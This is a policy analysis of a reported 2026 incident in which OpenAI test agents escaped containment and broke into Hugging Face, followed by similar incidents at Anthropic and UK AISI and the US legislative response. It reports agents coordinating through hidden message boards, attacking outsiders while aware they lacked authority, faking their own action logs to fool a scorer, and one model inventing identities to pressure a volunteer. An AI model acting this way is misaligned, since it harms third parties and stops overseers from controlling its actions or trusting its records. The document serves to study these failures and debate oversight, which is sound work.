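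Agents that were stuck on such tasks found ways to leave messages for one another inside OpenAI's internal systems and to reach the internet, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers. Many had already worked out their flags without using the specified weakness, but believed an automatic scorer would fail them for this. They hoped data at Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check whether they had used the specified weakness, so the attack did not improve their scores.

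Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish, though the company did not yet know whose model they ran on. The agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

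OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. A week later it said the agents had also got into four accounts on other companies' services. It reported no effect on its own customers' data.

### What the August reports found

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, as did three outside researchers it had invited to investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran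 on GPT-5.6 Sol, already on the market.

The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but they joined it anyway. They also experimented with faking the records of their own actions. The researchers found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people.

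By its own account, OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet. Jackson and Ford (2026) add in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that another team found related evidence on 27 June. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff rebuilt it, closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests, but the people leading the repair did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The nuclear industry failed in a similar way before Three Mile Island, when news of the earlier incident at Davis-Besse did not reach the operators who needed it.

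The outside investigation had serious limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could not read all of this, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also restricted the investigation to activity between 26 June and 13 July, although the activity began in May and continued until 19 July. The researchers could not question the main model. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

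The figures for scale are probably sound, because the researchers could trace most of a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their remit did not cover why training produced such behaviour or whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack. Jackson and Ford object that the company at fault chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The Kemeny Commission had far more time, and the nuclear industry did not choose its members.

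### Birkland's five elements

The break-in qualifies as a potential focusing event, but less neatly than an oil spill does.

The incident was sudden for the public, but not for OpenAI, where agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May. It also seemed unique at first, but within two weeks Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had both disclosed that models had attacked real targets during their tests. Such events were still rare, but anyone who wanted to treat them as routine now had a handful of cases to cite.

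The event did little harm, so it qualifies mainly because it showed that something worse could happen. Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more damage.

The harm also fell on an identifiable victim, Hugging Face. In Birkland's account, victims become campaigners for regulation, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI responded by calling for new laws. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done all this on their own. A few days later he asked OpenAI for full details and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

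Policymakers and the public seem to have learned of the event together, but in two stages. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the break-in on 20 July, before OpenAI had revealed its role. OpenAI disclosed that role a day after making the connection, which left little time to prepare an explanation, but it controlled most of the evidence for the next five weeks. Exxon had no such control in Alaska, where anyone with a camera could photograph the beaches. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other AI executives demanded more detail and that OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions by saying the company was still investigating.

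### Three readings of one event

The political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell examined 15 framing contests in a 2009 article on crisis exploitation, their term for using a crisis to change support for officials or policies. In their account, people first disagree about how much an event matters. Some call it an unfortunate incident that requires no change, others a threat to arrangements worth defending, and others proof that those arrangements were faulty. They then fight over blame, which affects who loses office and which policies survive.

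OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in July and a "warning shot" for the world in August, although a company at fault might be expected to play such an event down.

Some saw the break-in as the first real loss of control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if companies could not contain this one. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed a call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. The agents clearly acted outside OpenAI's limits, but it is less clear that OpenAI was unable to stop them. Nobody with the authority to stop the agents understood what they were doing until the day OpenAI's alert went off, but the company began shutting down the tests that same day. The event therefore fell short of level 4 on IST's scale, at which people can no longer reverse the situation.

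Many security specialists saw the incident as an ordinary failure of containment. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that test environments of this kind are notoriously insecure, and that one connected to a download service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their high-risk systems from the internet. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents had different causes, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the tests properly.

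The August reports support this criticism, since OpenAI had missed so many signs. But poor containment explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. Hundreds of them attacked a company that had nothing to do with their assigned task, and some noted in their reasoning that they probably had no authority to do so. Better containment would have prevented the break-in, but it wouldn't have changed the agents' tendency to act this way. The first two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports much of both.

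In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued that OpenAI's apology also worked as an advertisement, because it presented a control failure as proof of how capable the company's models were. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Klonick did not think it had staged the break-in. The historian Lee Vinsel calls the general pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to market its products.

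Klonick worries that this story leads legislators to the wrong remedy. A kill switch is the natural answer to an overpowering machine, and a bill in Congress proposed one the day after OpenAI's announcement. But if the problem is a company that disabled its safeguards and built a leaky test environment, the answer is incident reporting, independent audits of test environments, security standards and liability for harm to others. Klonick adds that a poor choice would be hard to undo, as with cookie notices on websites, which survive although they achieve little.

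The timeline supports Klonick on the kill switch. OpenAI could already stop its agents, but nobody at the company knew they needed stopping. However, the same bill would also have required companies to report incidents, so the two agendas overlap. In July, four weeks before the August reports, Klonick wrote that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". That now looks too simple, since the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw.

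OpenAI's motives are a reason to check its claims, but they do not make the claims false. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the July announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) agreed that OpenAI had turned a major security failure into publicity, but argued that the implications were real and went beyond one company. Later findings favour this view, since outside researchers described hundreds of agents coordinating with one another, which OpenAI's first announcement did not mention.

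### Little harm, easily dismissed

Gwern objects to relying on warning shots because people can easily dismiss events that, by definition, did little harm. Events before July 2026 fit this well. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites GTG-1002, a hacking campaign in which Anthropic's model Claude did much of the work under a human operator's direction. People had mostly forgotten it by the new year. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment and, without being told to, posted on public web pages. One of its researchers had learned of the unauthorised access from an email the model sent while the researcher was eating lunch in a park. Neither the media nor politicians reacted much.

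The Hugging Face break-in also hurt nobody, yet it made headlines around the world and prompted a bill within a day. So a warning can be useful even if nobody is hurt. The most likely reason for the difference is that this time a victim outside the company went to the police and published its own account first.

Gwern's objection is more accurate as a prediction of how people would argue. Critics called the event a publicity stunt or said that OpenAI's engineers had simply been careless. Few said that it did not matter because nobody was hurt. Still, the low harm made both criticisms easier to make, and it is hard to imagine anyone calling the event a publicity stunt if patients had died. A week after the disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, went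 further in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

### Who sees the warnings

Some insiders at OpenAI saw the break-in as the latest of several warnings, although it looked to the public like the first. One employee told Booth anonymously that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Models had escaped from test environments before, and staff had patched the gaps each time. The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, it revealed that it had shut down another internal model for leaving its test environment.

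According to Booth, no law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. California's SB 53 mostly requires a report only when someone is hurt. Its exception for models that deceive their developers might seem to cover the agents' faked records. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and that their small trials did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the version that legislators originally passed would have required disclosure.

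Three cases show how much the public depends on the organisation that ran the test:

| Organisation | What the models did | When it happened | When the organisation noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026, after activity since May | Partly in late May, fully on 20 July | 16 July (break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic | Broke into other organisations' systems | January 2026 | August, in a search of old records | After August |
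| UK AISI | Tried to plant malicious code in public software | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August |

Anthropic (2026) found the January case and three others only because it searched its records after the Hugging Face break-in. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases but missed some of the relevant files. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The number of publicly known incidents therefore depends partly on how thoroughly companies search.

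Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because a faulty set-up had connected the models to the real internet and the models had said they thought it was a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation and reckless in pursuing their tasks. A law written in August and based on the first explanation would have covered faulty connections but not the models' behaviour. The change went against Anthropic's interests, so companies do not always settle on the most flattering account.

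UK AISI had no product to sell, and its own choices were partly to blame for its incident. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. It stopped the tests within an hour of an alert and published its account a week later.

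The institute then investigated whether the model had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

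A public body can thus report its own near misses promptly, but only those that occur in its own tests, and most testing takes place inside companies. Anthropic has promised METR wider access than OpenAI gave, with at least eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and staff who may share confidential information. This access is also voluntary, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an airline without its permission.

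## What governments did after the Hugging Face incident

In the ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed shutdown powers, security standards, government testing of AI models and a ban on superintelligence. None of these had become law when senators left Washington in early October to campaign in the midterm elections. By then, President Donald Trump and the largest AI companies had signed a voluntary accord instead.

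### A kill-switch bill in two days

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In some emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down or restrict it. Fines could reach $2 million a day for a company without a kill switch and $20 million a day for one that disobeyed a shutdown order. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

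Two days is very little time to write such a bill, so the sponsors probably had much of it ready. Lieu was already co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI. The sponsors could easily connect a kill switch to the news because OpenAI's agents had acted outside the company's limits for weeks. But the sequence of events shows that OpenAI already had the power to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Would a kill switch or a shutdown order have helped? |
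|---|---|---|
| Late May and 27 June | Two OpenAI teams noticed signs of the agents' activity | Only if someone had understood the signs |
| 4–8 July | The agents crashed an internal service, and staff repaired it and restarted the tests | No, because OpenAI itself chose to restart |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No, because nobody with authority to stop them knew |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | No, because DHS would not have known which company to order |
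| 19–20 July | OpenAI received an alert, began shutting down the tests and identified the victim | OpenAI was already stopping them |

The bill's duty to report incidents might have helped more than the switch. If CISA's rules had extended that duty to what the first team saw in May, officials could have asked questions six weeks before the break-in. CISA would also have to decide whether the law applied to models that a company uses only internally, like the research model behind most of the attack.

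A kill switch could still help in a different emergency, such as one where a company knew its model was misbehaving but kept it running because customers depended on it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, pointed out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. That is a reasonable argument for the bill, but a weak one for treating it as the remedy for the July incident.

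The federal government already had some power to take a model off the market. In June the Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Export controls are a clumsy safety tool, however, and they probably could not have stopped a test inside an American company.

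### Standards for AI agents

Six weeks later, on 3 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the next bill to cite the break-in, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), it would tell the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, to publish guidance on using AI agents securely. Organisations would keep an up-to-date inventory of their agents, check what the agents did, and record it in logs that nobody could alter.

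The logs address a problem from July, when some of OpenAI's agents had experimented with faking the records of their own actions. The inventory is less relevant, because it lists the agents that an organisation runs itself and would not include an intruder's. Gottheimer complained that agents were running loose in networks and "nobody can see them or verify who built them". Hugging Face did have that problem with the agents that attacked it, since it could not tell whose they were.

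The standards would also be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. NIST would have a year to write the standards. Several technology companies backed the bill, including the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Their support made the bill easier to pass, but they probably backed it partly because it requires so little.

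### Warnings from inside the companies

Congress became much more active on AI in the second week of September, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Some researchers had resigned over safety, including one at Anthropic. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) credited these warnings with reviving several bills, including Lieu and Moran's.

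Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a bill in 2025 that would have the Energy Department test advanced models and assess the risk of incidents such as a loss of control. In September they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on it. They cited the summer's incidents and argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about the danger to computer systems. Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in.

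The broadest House bill was the Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, including information on whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That provision made the bill unpopular with some Democrats and some AI safety campaigners. Trahan called the bill "just the start".

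Two further proposals went beyond testing and transparency:

- Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected, in the headline of a November article, that the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI".
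- Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies legally liable, a project he shared with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. He also called for mandatory testing of models before release, on national security grounds.

Higher liability very probably made oil tanker owners more careful after 1990, which gives some support to the liability approach. But the July break-in did little damage, so ordinary compensation would have cost OpenAI very little. To change how a company runs its tests, a liability law would need penalties based on the danger as well as the loss. It would also have to influence companies whose mistakes could cause more damage than they could pay for.

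### Why the Senate talks stalled

The bill with the best chance came from Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar were saying that the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

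The September resignations made these talks more urgent but did not start them. The senators were building on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz had scheduled a committee session on AI before the August recess, then cancelled it to concentrate on child safety.

The senators had published no text by mid-September, but sources close to the talks described the main terms to Reuters. The draft included a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, as Stan (2026) summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof of this, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

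A duty of care fits the July failures better than a kill switch does. It would let a regulator or a court ask whether it was reasonable to switch off some of a model's safeguards and test it in an environment that turned out to have a way onto the internet. But companies would not know exactly what the law required until someone enforced it, and OpenAI could have argued that no reasonable precaution would have caught a previously unknown flaw.

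The bill's scope was also a problem. Cruz said the talks dealt with catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those, it would not apply to a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, which was a cyberattack.

The draft would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, although a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Senators had not settled how strong this power should be or who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations but wanted independent testing and strong federal standards. A power to block releases would have made little difference in July, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

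They also disagreed about federal preemption. Cruz wanted a national law to replace what he called a "burgeoning patchwork" of state rules, while Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. The same dispute had helped hold up oil-spill legislation for fourteen years. It is hard to settle because a weak federal law that overrides the states could leave companies facing fewer rules than before, so supporters of the California and New York laws could reasonably prefer no federal law at all. The three-year limit in the Frontier Act is one possible compromise, since the states would eventually regain their powers.

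The White House would have opposed even an agreed bill. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China if there were a moratorium. Other Republicans were less dismissive. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but thought regulation should begin with the industry.

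Congress also had very little time. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election on 3 November, and most Senate bills need 60 votes. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote on 16 September in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate that day to pass a simpler bill, with a kill switch controlled by companies instead of the government. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the weeks after it.

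The break-in happened less than four months before an election. After the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion, Congress had about six and a half months before the next election and still passed no major law. The calendar and Trump's opposition best explain why nothing passed in September. The senators' failure even to agree on a text had more to do with preemption and control over testing.

### The blocked bill and the voluntary accord

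On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, gave its name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers of frontier AI would have to:

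- put safety plans in place;
- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release;
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said federal standards also had to deal with state laws. He warned Congress against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner", the same complaint that critics had made about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The complaint was partly fair, because Warner wanted to create a new regulator without a vote on amendments. But Cruz himself had cancelled the committee session at which senators could have examined AI legislation more carefully.

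The enforceable security controls in Warner's bill probably came closest to addressing what went wrong in July, since the board could have set standards for sealing and monitoring tests. The 45-day rule would have given the board no access to a model that OpenAI planned to keep internal, and the power to block releases had the same gap.

| Proposal | Older than the break-in? | What it might have changed in July |
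|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably drafted earlier | Little, unless its reporting duty had covered the signs in May |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No | Logs that are harder to fake, if OpenAI had adopted the standards |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | Yes | Government tests might have revealed the agents' willingness to attack outsiders |
| Frontier Act | Older than the September warnings | Little, beyond a published safety plan |
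| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Builds on an earlier bill | A legal duty to contain tests, if it covered cyberattacks |
| Warner's AI Safety Board | No | Binding security rules for tests |
| Superintelligence ban | No | Nothing, unless the research model had the listed traits |
| Hawley-Murphy liability plan | No | A somewhat stronger financial reason to contain tests |

While Cruz was blocking Warner's bill, Trump was having lunch at the White House with the heads of the companies it would have regulated, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. That day Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed steps to take. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reported that these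 included internal monitoring, external reviews and oversight by company boards, but no legally binding rules. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quoted a comparison of the document to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, drily summarized its terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves.

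On paper, the accord addresses July's main failure, OpenAI's poor monitoring, more directly than the kill-switch bill does, but its weakness is enforcement. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching the largest share sales in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

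INPO, the American nuclear industry's voluntary body, is the best precedent for such an accord, but it worked alongside a regulator that could shut plants down. The AI accord has no comparable regulator. It does say that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which supporters of a later bill could quote.

### After the election

After the election, Congress still had a short session in which to pass these bills, and any not passed by early January would have to start again. Cruz had said that a committee session on the Senate draft would come after the vote at the earliest. Some proposals were already aimed at the next Congress. Lieu had privately suggested that Democratic leaders set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if they took control of the House. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported a month before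 the vote that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress.

A select committee could hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's approval. That would be useful because OpenAI had chosen its own investigators for the incident and limited what they saw. But select committees usually cannot write laws, and any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

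Trump's posts make a veto likely for anything resembling Warner's board. A veto is less likely for a bill that turned the September accord into law and overrode the states, since Trump signed the accord and his administration has favoured overriding the states. The threat of a veto also influences what legislators write, as it did with the liability cap in the Oil Pollution Act.

Supporters of a ban kept campaigning. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

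Britain made the main international proposal. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

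Burnham's stated worry was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, so the Hugging Face break-in was at most part of the motive. The nuclear precedents suggest that a promise to disclose incidents would be the easiest part to agree on, because governments would give up little by making it. American support is doubtful even for that, since American officials had urged other G20 members to take a hands-off approach to AI at a meeting in early September, six weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

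### How much of this was due to the break-in?

The break-in clearly influenced some of the government action that followed. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within two days, Gottheimer and Lawler's bill was a response to a series of incidents that began with the break-in, and Hawley investigated OpenAI because of it.

The break-in's part in the September surge is harder to judge. The surge came eight weeks after the break-in but within days of the employees' warnings, and Solender attributed the renewed interest in existing bills to the warnings. But Congress was away for much of August, and OpenAI and the outside researchers did not publish their findings until the 26th, so a delayed reaction to the break-in would also have appeared in September. The warnings were probably also easier to believe after hundreds of agents had attacked another company.

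ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by mid-September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were all asking for more government oversight. This is unusual because industries normally resist regulation. In his posts, Trump attacked these appeals more than he discussed the break-in, and the accord came out of a meeting with the executives. The appeals therefore probably explain the accord better than the break-in does.

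Worries about jobs and electricity bills drew attention away from safety. Warner argued that safety had to come before workforce questions, which suggests that the two were competing. In late September the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election dealt with what data centres add to electricity bills, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless. The break-in had not hurt any voters, but rising bills affect them every month.

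The break-in prompted senators to introduce bills but not to cancel a recess, and several talked as if the event that would force them to act had not happened yet. Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Schatz thought the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and could otherwise wait until after it.

The break-in very quickly led to a proposed bill, the second of the four outcomes on the scale, but the response went no further. Some binding rules took effect or moved closer to taking effect during these months, but governments had written them before the break-in. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August, a date set long before. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also predate the break-in, and neither clearly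 requires a company to report an event like it.

New York may be able to close that gap without another vote, because the state office that will oversee the RAISE Act could use its rule-making power to make companies report near misses.

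## Preparing legislation before the event

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran probably had much of the AI Kill Switch Act ready before the Hugging Face break-in, but Congress still had not passed it by late November. Lieu, the House Democrats' new caucus chair, then wanted Congress to adopt the shutdown powers before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

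Some people who worry about AI catastrophes want advocates and governments to prepare like this on purpose. Prepared legislation means bills, powers or institutions that someone drafts before an event so that a government can adopt them quickly after it. The case for it has four premises:

1. A serious AI event that society can recover from is likely.
2. The event will open a short policy window.
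3. Proposals that are ready when the window opens have an advantage.
4. A prepared proposal will be better than an improvised one.

### How well the premises hold up

Early writers on AI risk often doubted that there would be a recoverable event. They expected AI to seem safe until it was too late, which would make preparing for warning shots pointless. People who now expect warning shots point out that companies replace their models often, so a model that expected to be replaced might make a clumsy early attempt to escape. They also note that models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one could attack and fail. The Hugging Face break-in was recoverable, but the next serious event may not be.

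The window for passing legislation may be very short, or may not open at all. The Senate's AI talks went from hopeful to stalled in 19 days, and COVID-19 hardly opened a window for prevention.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that a warning shot alone would not slow a race between AI developers. In its model, a developer compares the payoff from deploying first with the payoff from letting a rival go first. The developer would lose the same amount, *D*, in a disaster whoever caused it, so *D* cancels out of the comparison. If the developer thinks its own system is safer, a warning shot gives it more reason to hurry. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it goes first and 20% if its rival does. Going first then reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × *D*, and a warning shot increases that benefit by raising the developer's estimate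 of *D*.

The result depends on the assumption that the loser of the race gets almost nothing. The paper makes an exception for an event severe enough that regulators change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm. The model is therefore a reason to have rules ready before a disaster, because alarm without new rules might only speed up the race.

The best-supported premise is that having a proposal ready helps. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines very probably saved years after Chernobyl, and much of the Oil Pollution Act came from old drafts. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue plan for banks less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Timothy Geithner, who then ran the New York Federal Reserve, summed up the period as "plan beats no plan". But a ready plan can still meet long opposition, as the Hart-Rudman plan for a homeland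 security agency did.

The claim that preparation makes a proposal better is much weaker. The hasty Sarbanes-Oxley loan ban was a mistake, but the evidence for Levitt's long-prepared ban on auditors' other services was poor too. A prepared proposal may also have little to do with the disaster. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. That was probably a good rule, but the problem with thalidomide was its safety. Drafting early improves a proposal only if people use the extra time to look for mistakes.

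### Friedman and the ideas "lying around"

Advocates of preparation often quote the economist Milton Friedman. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of people like himself was to develop alternatives and keep them available until they became politically possible. The blog post *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces the passage.

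Kingdon published a similar account two years later, but he was describing how policy changes, while Friedman was telling allies what to do. Kingdon also thought that an election or a shift in the national mood could open a policy window without a crisis. The spray-can bans of the 1970s and the EU's duties for general-purpose AI suggest that Friedman went too far in saying that only a crisis produces real change.

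Some advocates prefer to cite Kingdon or Birkland because Friedman is a divisive figure. He campaigned for free markets, and critics such as Naomi Klein accuse his followers of using disasters to push through deregulation and privatisation while the public was too distracted to resist. Even Cory Doctorow, who agrees with the remark, calls Friedman "a monster" at the start of *Ideas Lying Around* (Pluralistic, 2023). A legislator who hears the quotation may wonder whether an AI proposal is part of a wider political programme.

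Publishing the draft well before the event is a better answer to the charge of exploiting a tragedy than citing Kingdon, because it lets people criticise the draft while they are calm. The charge is about the tactic and would apply to any cause, so citing Kingdon doesn't answer it.

### What can be ready in advance

| What to prepare | What it involves | Must it exist before the event? |
|---|---|---|
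| Draft bill | Finished text and a sponsor | No, but it saves time |
| Emergency powers | Defined triggers, powers and limits | Yes, to be useful in the first days |
| Incident reporting | A duty to tell officials about failures and near misses | Yes, or officials may never hear of them |
| Investigation body | Staff with a legal right to see company records | Yes, or evidence may disappear |
| Technical standards | Agreed ways to seal, monitor and shut down tests | Preferably, since they can take a year to write |
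| Treaty text | Duties that governments have already discussed | No, but it saves time |
| Trained staff | Engineers and officials who have practised together | Yes |
| Coalition | Legislators and groups that already support the proposal | Yes |

Most of this work has to be finished before a disaster happens, and some of the rules must already be in force, because a government cannot hire and train investigators in a week.

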